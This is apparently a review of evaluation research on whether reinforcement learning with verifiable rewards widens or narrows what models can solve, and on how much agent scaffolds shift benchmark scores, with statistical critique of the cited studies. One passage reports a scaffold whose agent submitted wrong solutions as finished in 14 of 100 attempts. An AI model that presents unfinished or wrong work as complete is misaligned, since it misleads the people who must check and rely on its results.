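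Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR increases how often a model finds some solutions it could already find, but makes it lose others. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. The base model also assigned the trained model's answers as high a probability as its own most typical ones. *Distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, had a different effect. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model along the whole pass@k curve, so comparing these curves can detect a broader ability when training produces one.

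Some of this evidence is thin. If training had no effect on which AIME problems a model can solve, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The probability analysis covered only two problems. In a comparison of six training algorithms, pass@256 on the unseen problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the six scored slightly above the base model's 69.1%. The loss of breadth therefore depends on the algorithm and on how long training continues. Yang's statistical test confirmed only one of nine such comparisons, and that one narrowly. Yang interprets a crossing as a sign that training has moved success from some problems to others, rather than as a fixed ceiling set by the base model.

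### How reinforcement learning concentrates probability

Many of these studies use an algorithm called GRPO. For each problem the model makes a group of attempts, often eight, and each attempt earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The algorithm then compares each attempt with its group:

```
advantage  =  (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If one of eight attempts is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and that of each other attempt is −0.38. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the problem contributes nothing to the update.

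Suppose a model solves a geometry problem by algebra in 30% of its attempts and by a drawing argument in 2%. A group of eight attempts contains on average 2.4 solutions by algebra and 0.16 by drawing, so training reinforces algebra far more often. Algebra then becomes more probable, and the next group contains even fewer drawing arguments on average. This does no harm on that problem, because algebra works, but the model uses the same weights for every problem, so the preference for algebra can spread to a problem that only the drawing argument solves.

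Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls the result *pass@k inversion* and traces it to problems that the base model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time, so training seldom reinforces the correct solution. Yet with 256 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of solving that problem at least once.

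In a deliberately simplified model, Zhou assumes that training eventually pushes each problem's success probability to either 1 or 0. If one problem goes from 0.5 to 1 and another from 0.01 to 0, average pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 50%, while average pass@256 falls from 96.2% to 50%. The drop on the second problem barely affects pass@1 because the model rarely solved it in one attempt. At k = 256, that drop outweighs the gain on the first problem, which the model was already almost certain to solve.

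To test this account, Zhou sorted 3,000 mathematics problems by how often the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved them. Zhou focused on problems that the model had a less than 10% chance of solving in one attempt but a more than 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. Over three training runs, GRPO lowered pass@256 on these problems by an average of 39 points, and the trained model no longer solved 654 that the base model had solved.

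Zhou then changed the training rule. Wherever the base model had failed all eight trial attempts, a penalty for departing from the base model's probabilities replaced the usual update. The number of lost problems fell to 91. On a separate test set the results were:

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with the penalty | 29.0% | 73.0% |

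The benefit of the penalty appeared in all three training runs. The inversion itself is barely visible on this test set, because ordinary GRPO finished only 0.8 points below the base model and the standard deviation between training runs was 0.7. An appendix gives about 201 lost problems across all categories, which is fewer than the 654 given for a single category, so both figures can be right only if they refer to different sets of problems. The experiments cover only mathematics and one model family.

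### Training only on failures

If the loss of breadth comes from reinforcing solutions that the model already finds, training on other problems should avoid that loss. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about 7,500 training problems. The model attempted each problem eight times per pass through the data.

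The study starts from the slope of the pass@k formula. For a problem with success probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. With k = 256, this multiplier is 256 at p = 0 but only about 4 × 10⁻¹³ at p = 1/8. So once a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, further training on it can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256. The study calls such updates *overtraining* with respect to pass@256. However, one success in eight attempts gives only a rough estimate of p, and the model may have succeeded by luck on a problem with a much smaller p.

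In the main experiment, the researchers trained separate models on problems with 0, 1, 4 or 8 successes in eight attempts. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower it, and the drop tended to grow with the number of successes. A model can learn from eight failures here because the researchers gave each failure a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group's average. The updates make the sampled wrong answers less probable, which leaves more probability for other answers, including correct ones.

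Ordinary training also ran too long. From the 5th to the 20th pass through the data, average pass@1 on the two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after the 5th pass preserved much of the range of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts.

The overtraining study goes further and argues that RLVR does add new abilities, but that losses on other problems hide these gains in the average. The fully trained model solved 38 of the 265 test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but no longer solved 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved.

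The evidence for the losses is much stronger than the evidence for the gains. Going from no successes to one on a problem is weak evidence of a gain, because if the probability of success hadn't changed, a single success would be equally likely to fall in either set of 256 attempts. Under the same assumption, five successes would all fall in the later set about 3% of the time. Only 3 of the 38 gained problems had five or more successes, and a few such cases among 976 problems could be luck. By comparison, 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five successes before training.

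The study's own training method gives most of the weight to problems with few or no successes. After training, pass@256 was 0.4, 0 and 0.2 points above the base model's on three benchmarks, and 10 points (three problems) above it on AIME 2025. Each result comes from a single training run. The results show that training can raise pass@1 by 2.5 to 13 points without narrowing the range of problems the model can solve, but they provide little evidence about whether training widens that range.

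### Did the base models guess?

Mathematics benchmarks usually check only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model that guesses well could therefore match a trained model at large k without solving the problems.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the written reasoning were correct. They call this metric CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought". They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version, and had a smaller language model judge the reasoning in each attempt several times.

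The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The lead was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. Training made less difference on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, because the base model soon found correct solutions with sound reasoning. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, possibly because many of its problems are about physics and the training data contained only mathematics.

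Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 30% of the time. If a fifth of the attempts are sound, the average reward is 0.42. Sound attempts earn more than this on average and flawed ones less, so GRPO makes sound reasoning more probable. The argument fails if a flawed shortcut gets the right answer more often than sound reasoning, which they acknowledge can happen.

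Yue and colleagues had already checked for guessing by reading solutions by hand. Of the 25 hardest school-arithmetic problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. On AIME 2024 the figure was 5 of 6, excluding one unclear case. These samples are too small to rule out that guesses account for a few points on a curve. But guessing is a poor explanation for why the base models also caught up in programming, since a guess will almost never pass a full set of unit tests. The judge in the CoT-Pass@K experiment can also make mistakes, and at k = 1,024 even rare wrong approvals add up. So guessing probably explains part of the catching up in competition mathematics, but not the whole pattern.

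### An agent that can search

The experiments so far used single answers. An agent can also look things up, and the result of one step can make the next step possible. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of film X?", an agent may have to find the director's name before it can search for that person.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a metric for agents called PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use at most T rounds of interaction with the environment. When T = 0, the agent has no tools and the metric is ordinary pass@k.

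They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three categories of 100 problems: mathematics without tools, questions that need two independent searches, and questions that need two searches in sequence. Each question came with ten paragraphs to search, two of them relevant. The researchers trained two further versions of the model on the same 200 search questions. One learned by supervised fine-tuning on constructed example solutions and the other by reinforcement learning with GRPO. Each version made 64 attempts at every problem for each value of T. The table shows how many problems each version solved at least once, with up to five rounds where search was available:

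| Category | Base | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement-learned | Gained and lost by reinforcement learning, against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 and 3 |
| Independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 and 1 |
| Sequential searches | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 and 1 |

On the sequential questions, which model scores higher again depends on k, but the pattern is the reverse of the one in the mathematics studies. At pass@1 the base model scored 36.3% and the reinforcement-learned model 33.5%. At k = 4 they were almost level, and at k = 64 the reinforcement-learned model led by 4 points. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent can do, specifically on tasks that require sequential searching.

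Their numbers do not establish this. The two models differ on only six sequential questions, with five gained and one lost. If neither model were better, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 2 × (1 + 6)/2⁶, or about 0.22, by the exact form of McNemar's test. The mathematics category also had six changes, though the training included no mathematics and did not change the tools used there. The independent searches also split five to one, so the results do not show a gain specific to sequential tasks. Pooling both search categories gives ten gained and two lost, with a p-value of about 0.04. This is some evidence of a general improvement at search, but the paper makes a different claim.

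Other details support the same conclusion. A version of the reinforcement-learned model saved 150 training steps earlier solved 78 sequential questions instead of 81. When Zhai and colleagues simulated new sets of 64 attempts from the observed success rates, the model solved 77.2 questions on average, because it had answered many of the 81 correctly in very few attempts. The average gain was 5.0 problems and the average loss was 2.7. The 95% interval for the gain was 2 to 8. Zhai and colleagues point out that this lies above zero, but a count of gained problems can never be negative, and the interval also excludes zero in the mathematics control.

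The comparison between the two trained versions is stronger. The reinforcement-learned model solved nine sequential questions that the fine-tuned one missed, and missed one that the fine-tuned one solved (p ≈ 0.02). Both were trained on the same questions, so the training method is a plausible cause of the difference. Fine-tuning also narrowed the agent's behaviour. In 64 attempts per question, the fine-tuned model produced about 15 different sequences of searches, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the reinforcement-learned one. However, this is one of several comparisons and covers only one training run per method. The fine-tuning examples also followed a fixed template, and better examples might have given a different result.

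Results for the metric's second dimension, the number of rounds, also don't fully match the theory. The base model solved 67 of the 100 sequential questions with a single round and 64 attempts, although Zhai and colleagues argue that retrying with one search can never replace the second search. The model may have guessed the intermediate step from what it already knew. Its pass@1 on independent searches also fell from 31.6% with two rounds to 18.6% with five, despite their proof that more rounds can never lower the score. The proof assumes that an agent ignores rounds it does not need, but a real agent may keep searching when it should answer.

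Other evidence for agents is more favourable to training. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared models before and after training on FrozenLake, a grid navigation game, and on programming over several turns. The trained models stayed ahead of their base models at every number of attempts tested, with three training algorithms and several model families. So base models do not always catch up as Yue and colleagues saw, although these ones might still do so with more attempts than were tested.

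### Why "solvable with unlimited attempts" is almost an empty idea

Zhai and colleagues define an agent's capability boundary as the set of problems it can solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Training would then add a new ability if it let the agent solve a problem outside the base model's boundary.

With ordinary sampling at any temperature above 0, a language model has some chance of solving nearly every problem. The function that turns its internal scores into probabilities never returns exactly zero, so every token has some chance of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also above zero. Any correct solution that fits within the length limit will therefore almost certainly appear given enough attempts. In this sense, the model can solve nearly every problem both before and after training, so training adds no new abilities.

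A solution of 1,000 tokens has a probability of only about 10⁻⁴⁶, even if each token has a 90% chance. Yue and colleagues also concede that, with an astronomically large k, even choosing tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution.

Some sampling settings do give certain answers a probability of exactly zero. Several of these studies limited sampling to the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Greedy decoding, in theory, rules out every answer but one. In those cases, the boundary between possible and impossible answers depends on a setting that the evaluator can change without changing the model.

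A usable boundary between solved and unsolved problems needs a finite k. If p is the chance of success on a single attempt, a problem has an even chance of at least one success in 64 attempts when p is about 1.1%, and in 256 attempts when p is about 0.27%. "Solved at k = 64" therefore means roughly that p is above 1%, but the cutoff is imprecise over a wide range on either side. If the same unchanged model attempts a problem with p = 1% in two separate sets of 64, then about half the time it will solve the problem in one set but not in the other. Zero successes in 64 attempts is consistent with any p up to about 4.6%, at 95% confidence.

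A rise in pass@256 can also come entirely from more frequent success. If the success rate per attempt goes from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts goes from 23% to 92%. On a plot, this would look like broader ability, although the base model already solved the problem once in a thousand attempts. Zhai and colleagues similarly conclude from their analysis that reinforcement learning shifted probability among strategies their agent's base model already had.

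*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that researchers should ask what reinforcement learning can do from a given starting point, because whether it creates new capabilities has no general answer. In the paper's synthetic experiments, reinforcement learning improved only models that already reached some complete solutions. Mastering the individual steps was not enough. After the researchers taught a model to combine steps and it began to reach complete solutions, reinforcement learning produced large gains. The paper also found that which solutions count as reachable depends on the number of attempts and the test problems.

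The distinction between new ability and more frequent success is still useful, but it is a matter of degree. If an agent solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, almost no one can use it for that task. Training that raises the success rate to one in three therefore gives users something new, even though the base model could solve the task in principle. Raising the rate from one in three to two in three reduces the number of retries they need.

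### What each kind of score supports

A rise in pass@1 after training, if larger than the noise, is evidence that the model now succeeds more often on average on these tasks and under these conditions. It does not show whether the model solves tasks it previously could not. On the unseen competition problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, but the number of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

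avg@k supports the same claim with less noise, and averaging 64 attempts makes it no broader. But a developer who has run 64 attempts per task already has the data for every pass@k up to 64. Publishing the number of successes for each task, before and after training, would let readers calculate the curve and count the tasks gained and lost.

A full pass@k curve supports a claim about a range of attempt counts, for example that the trained model solves more tasks at least once than the untrained model for every k from 1 to 256. The claim also requires a test that compares the two models task by task, and a checker that can't be passed by guessing. It applies only to the sampling settings and interaction limits tested, and doesn't extend to larger values of k.

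A paper that claims a new ability should name the tasks and report many more attempts at them by the base model. Zhai and colleagues found five sequential questions that only the reinforcement-learned agent solved. Giving the base model another 1,000 attempts at each would have added 5,000 attempts to the 32,000 it had already made at the sequential questions. If it had failed all 1,000 new attempts at a question, its success probability on that question would very likely be below 0.3%.

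## How much does the scaffold move the score of an unchanged model?

Published estimates of how much changing the scaffold moves an unchanged model's score range from under one point to 48 points. Many of the larger figures come from single runs on a few dozen tasks, or from comparing a good scaffold with a poor one. Experiments with well-made scaffolds and repeated runs mostly find differences of a few points. They also find some larger differences with one model that shrink or reverse with another.

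### Gaps of up to 48 points

The best-known large gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project that Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) describe in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. On several benchmarks they ran each model in a scaffold built for that benchmark and in a generalist scaffold, which has the same general-purpose tools and prompts everywhere. For bug fixing, the specialised scaffold was SWE-agent, which has its own commands for editing code. The leaderboard page *SWE-bench Verified Mini* covers 50 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with one run for each of these results:

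| Model | SWE-agent | Generalist scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% for $506 | 34% for $128 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 46% for $163 | 12% for $58 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 54% for $259 | 6% for $87 |

A score based on 50 tasks is noisy. On the same page, two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 in an unchanged scaffold differ by 14 points. Sonnet 4.5 solved 34 tasks in SWE-agent and 17 in the generalist scaffold, a 34-point gap that is still too large to be chance. Even with the smallest possible overlap, where 33 tasks were solved only in SWE-agent and 16 only in the generalist scaffold, McNemar's test would give (17 − 1)²/49 = 5.2, above the 3.84 needed for significance.

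These gaps measure how much a model loses in a scaffold poorly suited to the task. SWE-agent scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons, and some of the lower scores look like the result of faults. OpenAI's o3 solved 46% of the tasks in one scaffold and none in the other, where the run cost $586. Kapoor and colleagues warn that scaffolds can fail silently, and they had to repair several after an API change broke them with o3 and o4-mini. It is unknown whether an undetected fault caused o3's zero.

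Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard has stopped adding new models. One of its last updates concerns CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of research papers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in Claude Code, far more than in the scaffold the project had used before. Correcting the grading by hand added about another 18 points, raising the score to 95.5%.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled comparison and published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Five models answered 139 GAIA questions three times each in three scaffolds. *ReAct* is the ordinary loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. *Planner-Actor-Rater* gives the model three roles in turn, with the rater reviewing progress. *Planner-then-executor* has the model write a plan without tools and then carry it out. On the 86 harder questions, the best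 and worst scaffold for each model differed by this many points:

| Model | All attempts | Without attempts that hit an API bug |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

The bug cut short some attempts with Anthropic's models, mainly in the two planning scaffolds. Starace's headline gap of 28 points for Opus leaves these attempts out, which assumes they would have succeeded as often as the rest. Counting them as failures gives a gap of 14 points. The bug occurred when a web tool returned an error, so the affected questions may have been harder than average, in which case the true gap is between 14 and 28 points.

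The gap for Opus is also weak evidence about the effect of planning, because ReAct had a web browser while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Compared with ReAct, those two multiplied Opus's odds of success by similar factors, 3.3 and 3.6, so the tools may account for much of the gap. The organisation of the work clearly did matter for Haiku on the easier questions, where Planner-then-executor got only 22.6% right, well below Planner-Actor-Rater with the same tools.

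The smallest gaps in the table may be noise. Among three equally good scaffolds, as among three reruns, the best score exceeds the worst by 1.7 standard deviations on average. If the mean p(1 − p) is 0.1, as in the earlier examples, 258 attempts give a standard deviation of 2.0 points and an expected gap of 3.3 points. GPT-5.5's gap of 6 points is not far above that. Its confidence interval excludes zero, but this is weak evidence of a real difference because a best-minus-worst gap can never be negative.

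### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that when leading models of comparable strength are tested on long tasks, scores often vary as much between scaffolds as between models, or more. They call this the "Binding Constraint Thesis". They reason that the model receives only the context the scaffold builds for it, retains nothing else between steps, and can recover from an error only if the scaffold returns that error to it.

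One study tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with two runs of each combination. The minimal scaffold never shortens the context or retries a failed tool call. The improved scaffold does both, and the full scaffold also checks each step, detects loops and can return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
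| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The variance between scaffolds averages 18.5 squared points and the variance between models 2.4, a ratio of 7.8. But Zhang and colleagues chose models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, which keeps the variance between models small. With a mean p(1 − p) of 0.1, three identical models would show a variance of about 3.3 squared points from chance alone, so the 2.4 is indistinguishable from noise. The six ranking changes that Zhang and colleagues count in nine comparisons are also indistinguishable from noise, since identical models would produce 4.5 on average.

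Moving from the minimal to the full scaffold raises the average score of the three models by 10 points, with a standard error of about 1.8, so the scaffold's effect in this experiment is real. But the minimal scaffold was designed to lack useful features that the full one adds, and two finished products may differ by less.

Their evidence from public leaderboards has a similar weakness. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, six leading models span 4.9 points in one scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 gains 9.5 points by moving from that scaffold to Claude Code. But comparing only the top six entries makes the differences between models look small. Other examples come from developers who improved a scaffold using the benchmark itself. GPT-5.4, for instance, rose from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2 after an automated search for a better scaffold. The best score from such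 a search is partly due to luck, as is the best score from ten runs.

With a different choice of models, the model affects the score more than the scaffold does. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), whose results Liu and Han (2026) cite in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, the scores of twelve models in one scaffold span 16.8 points, while those of one model in five scaffolds span 4.9. The first range is 3.4 times the second, but if all the scores came from the same bell curve, having twelve scores instead of five would widen the range only about 1.4 times.

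### Comparing a scaffold swap with a rerun

A score difference between two scaffolds is evidence of a scaffold effect only if it is larger than the difference expected from rerunning one of them. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the scores of unchanged agents varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across reruns, but most scaffold comparisons include no rerun.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, illustrate the difficulty. They ran two models once each in the scaffolds Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger set of command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48%, 50% and 50%, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38%, 46% and 46%. The 95% interval for the 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points, so it could be a scaffold effect or the luck of one run. (Their breakdown of failures gives slightly different counts of solved tasks, which would make the largest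 gap 10 points.)

Liu and Han added the missing reruns. They ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds as shipped. One of these, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single shell tool and never shortens the context. Claude Code and OpenCode have separate tools for reading and editing files, long system prompts and automatic shortening. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, divided into the 45 that human annotators had rated hardest and 447 others, of which 445 could be scored. Every model had at least one rerun. Four models also attempted the larger set, with these success rates (two figures mean two runs):

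| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.4% | 93.1% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6% | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% |

Four models and three pairs of scaffolds make twelve comparisons. In eight of them, the whole 90% confidence interval lies within 5 points of zero, which is stronger than failing to find a difference because it excludes a larger one. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2. On the 45 hardest tasks, no pair of scaffolds differs detectably when averaged over all seven models, and each scaffold comes first with two of them. (The seventh model has a tie.)

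The reruns prevented at least one false report of a scaffold effect. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap is 1.8 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

#### What the flip rate can detect

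Liu and Han also counted *flips*, the tasks that pass in one run and fail in another. On the hardest tasks, the median flip rate was 13% for a rerun, 13% for a change of scaffold, and 26% for a change of model.

A short calculation shows what to make of this. If agent A solves a task with probability p_A, two of its attempts disagree with probability 2p_A(1 − p_A). An attempt by A and one by B disagree with probability p_A(1 − p_B) + p_B(1 − p_A). Rearranging and averaging over tasks gives:

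```
flip rate between A and B  =  average of A's and B's rerun flip rates
                              +  mean over tasks of (p_A − p_B)²
```

The extra flips therefore measure the squared difference between the agents' success probabilities. A scaffold that adds 5 points on every task raises the flip rate by only 0.05², or a quarter of a point, which is too small to detect in these data. Equal flip rates are still evidence against each scaffold having its own group of tasks it is good at. If one scaffold were 50 points better than another on a tenth of the tasks and 50 points worse on a different tenth, their average scores would match, but the flip rate would rise by 5 points. The extra 13 points from changing the model correspond to a typical difference of about 36 points on a single task.

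Two other checks support this. When the same model attempted a task in two different scaffolds, the sets of files it edited were almost as similar as when it attempted the task twice in one scaffold. There were also 12 tasks that exactly one of two scaffolds solved in each run. The same scaffold succeeded both times on 5 of them, and the successful scaffold changed between runs on the other 7.

Scaffolds can affect how an agent fails even when the number of failures is similar. In Vats and Golev's classification, OpenHands submitted a wrong solution as finished in 14 of 100 attempts, while Goose never did and usually stopped without a solution when stuck. That difference would matter to anyone who has to check the agent's work.

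### OpenCode, behind on one model and ahead on another

With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger task set, OpenCode scores 7.9 points lower than Claude Code and 9.2 points lower than mini-SWE-agent. The 90% intervals for these gaps lie above 4.8 and 6.1 points respectively, so run-to-run variation alone does not explain them.

Liu and Han trace the deficit to a limit of about 32,000 tokens on a single response from the model. Qwen3.8-27B sometimes reasons for so long that it reaches this limit. Claude Code then prompts it to continue, which happened in 52 attempts. OpenCode does not, and 34 of its attempts ended with a truncated response. Of those, 33 failed. If all 33 had succeeded, OpenCode would have gained 7.4 points, nearly the whole deficit.

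A follow-up experiment suggests a smaller effect. Liu and Han took 73 tasks on which OpenCode had hit the limit and ran them twice with the old limit and twice with a higher one. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.076). It amounts to 6.5 more tasks per run, or 1.5 percentage points on the full set of 445. Unless the higher limit also helps on other tasks, truncation explains only a small part of the deficit, and the cause of the rest is unknown. No OpenCode attempt on this set reached a time limit, so time limits are not responsible.

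With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, the same scaffold, OpenCode, is ahead. It solved 27 tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. The average lead is 14 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. Getting similar results in both runs makes a fluke less likely, although this is the most extreme of 21 comparisons on those tasks. On the other 445 tasks the lead is only 1.8 points, so it is about 3 points across all 490.

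Comparing "9 behind" with "14 ahead" therefore mixes two sets of tasks as well as two models. On the larger set alone, OpenCode is 9.2 points behind mini-SWE-agent with Qwen3.8-27B and 1.8 ahead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. That is still a swing of 11 points, and a test rejects the hypothesis that the difference between these two scaffolds is the same for all four models (p < 0.001). The effect of the scaffold depends on the model, which statisticians call an *interaction*. A developer would avoid OpenCode based on the Qwen results but might prefer it based on the DeepSeek results.

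Other experiments also found interactions between model and scaffold. Starace's test for an interaction was significant at every level of data cleaning, and on the harder questions Planner-Actor-Rater had a clear advantage over ReAct with Anthropic's models but not with Gemini or GPT-5.5. On web-browsing tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct. Settings can interact with scaffolds too. When Liu and Han turned off the reasoning that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writes before answering, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two scaffolds, though the 11-point drop amounts to only five tasks.

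### What it means for a scaffold to explain 0.3% of the variance

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired SWE-bench Pro and used the resulting 642 tasks to compare three open-weight models in three scaffolds, with one counted attempt per task:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
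| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

They then divided the variance of the individual pass-or-fail results into parts. The task accounts for 32%, the model for 2.7%, the scaffold for 0.3% and the interaction of model and scaffold for 0.4%. The remaining 65% is unexplained. It includes luck and, because each combination was attempted only once, any tendency of a model or scaffold to do better on particular tasks.

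Variance shares such as the scaffold's 0.3% are always small when the outcomes are single passes and failures. If one scaffold solved 45% of tasks and another 55%, the scaffold would explain only 1% of the variance, although most developers would consider 10 points a large improvement. In the table, 0.3% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.3 points between the scaffolds' average scores, and 2.7% to about 3.9 points between the models'. On this scale, the model matters about three times as much as the scaffold, although its share of the variance is nine times as large.

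Even that ratio depends on including Inkling, the weakest of the three models. Without it, the remaining two differ by 0.9 points on average, and their scores vary by 0.9 and 1.7 points between scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues could fairly call GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 comparable and say that the scaffold matters as much as the choice between them. Whether the model or the scaffold matters more depends on how different the models and scaffolds in the comparison are.

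### Why the estimates disagree

Missing reruns and small task sets explain part of the disagreement, though not the 34-point gaps. Some of those large gaps reflect the quality of the adapter, the code that passes the scaffold its task and collects its answer. Liu and Han cite *Claw-SWE-bench* (2026), which compares five scaffolds with one model and reports scores spanning 27.4 points. Replacing a minimal adapter with a complete one raised the score of one of these scaffolds from 19.1% to 73.4%, a gain of 54 points, twice the range between the scaffolds.

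Less dramatic faults of this kind are common. OpenCode downloads its file-search program on first use, which fails in a container without internet access, so Liu and Han installed the program beforehand. Dan and colleagues had to patch some containers before Pi and OpenCode would install. In 13 attempts, an agent rebuilt part of a project with the scaffold's version of Node (a JavaScript runtime), and the checker, which used another version, crashed. A user would experience only some of these problems, so it is debatable which of them should count in the scaffold's score.

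The scaffold's effect also depends on the strength of the model, but not consistently. Inkling's scores vary more between scaffolds than those of the stronger GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Liu and Han cite one experiment in which better context management nearly doubled a small model's score when its context was limited to 20,000 tokens, and another in which capable models did equally well with only a shell. Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. Excluding the attempts that hit the bug, this was true on the easier questions, where the gaps for Haiku, Sonnet and Opus were 25, 13 and 3 points, but not on the harder ones, where they were 26, 22 and 28.

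A ceiling effect explains part of this pattern. An agent that already solves 96% of the tasks can gain at most 4 points from any scaffold, so the differences might be larger on harder tasks. On the 51 hardest tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 solved 45 in each of two scaffolds and 41 in Pi, a gap of 8 points, compared with under 2 on the full benchmark. However, a difference of four tasks is too small to be sure of. Models fine-tuned in one scaffold can lose much more when moved to another.

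The model may also change between runs that are meant to use the same one. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice, and that services such as OpenRouter, which route requests to several providers, may serve versions with different numerical precision under the same name. Vats and Golev used OpenRouter with its default settings. If two scaffolds run on different days or reach different providers, some of the gap between their scores may come from differences in the model.

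### Tokens and money

Some scaffolds use several times as many tokens as others that solve a similar number of tasks. The largest reported ratio, and the least certain, comes from Vats and Golev, who found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, with a similar number of turns. Their figures for Goose with Qwen 3.6 Plus work out to about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 per turn. Scaffolds normally resend the whole context every turn, and even mini-SWE-agent's short instructions and task description came to about 1,400 tokens in Liu and Han's measurements. Goose's counter therefore probably leaves out most of the repeated text. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as a possible cause but still treat the ratio as robust.

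Liu and Han instead priced each attempt from its own token counts, with separate rates for new input, repeated input that the provider has stored (*cached* input) and output. The costliest scaffold's average cost per attempt, divided by the cheapest's, was:

| Model and tasks | Costliest ÷ cheapest |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 447 tasks | 1.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 45 hardest | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 45 hardest | 1.5 |
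| HY4-Preview, 45 hardest | 1.7 and 2.0 (two runs) |
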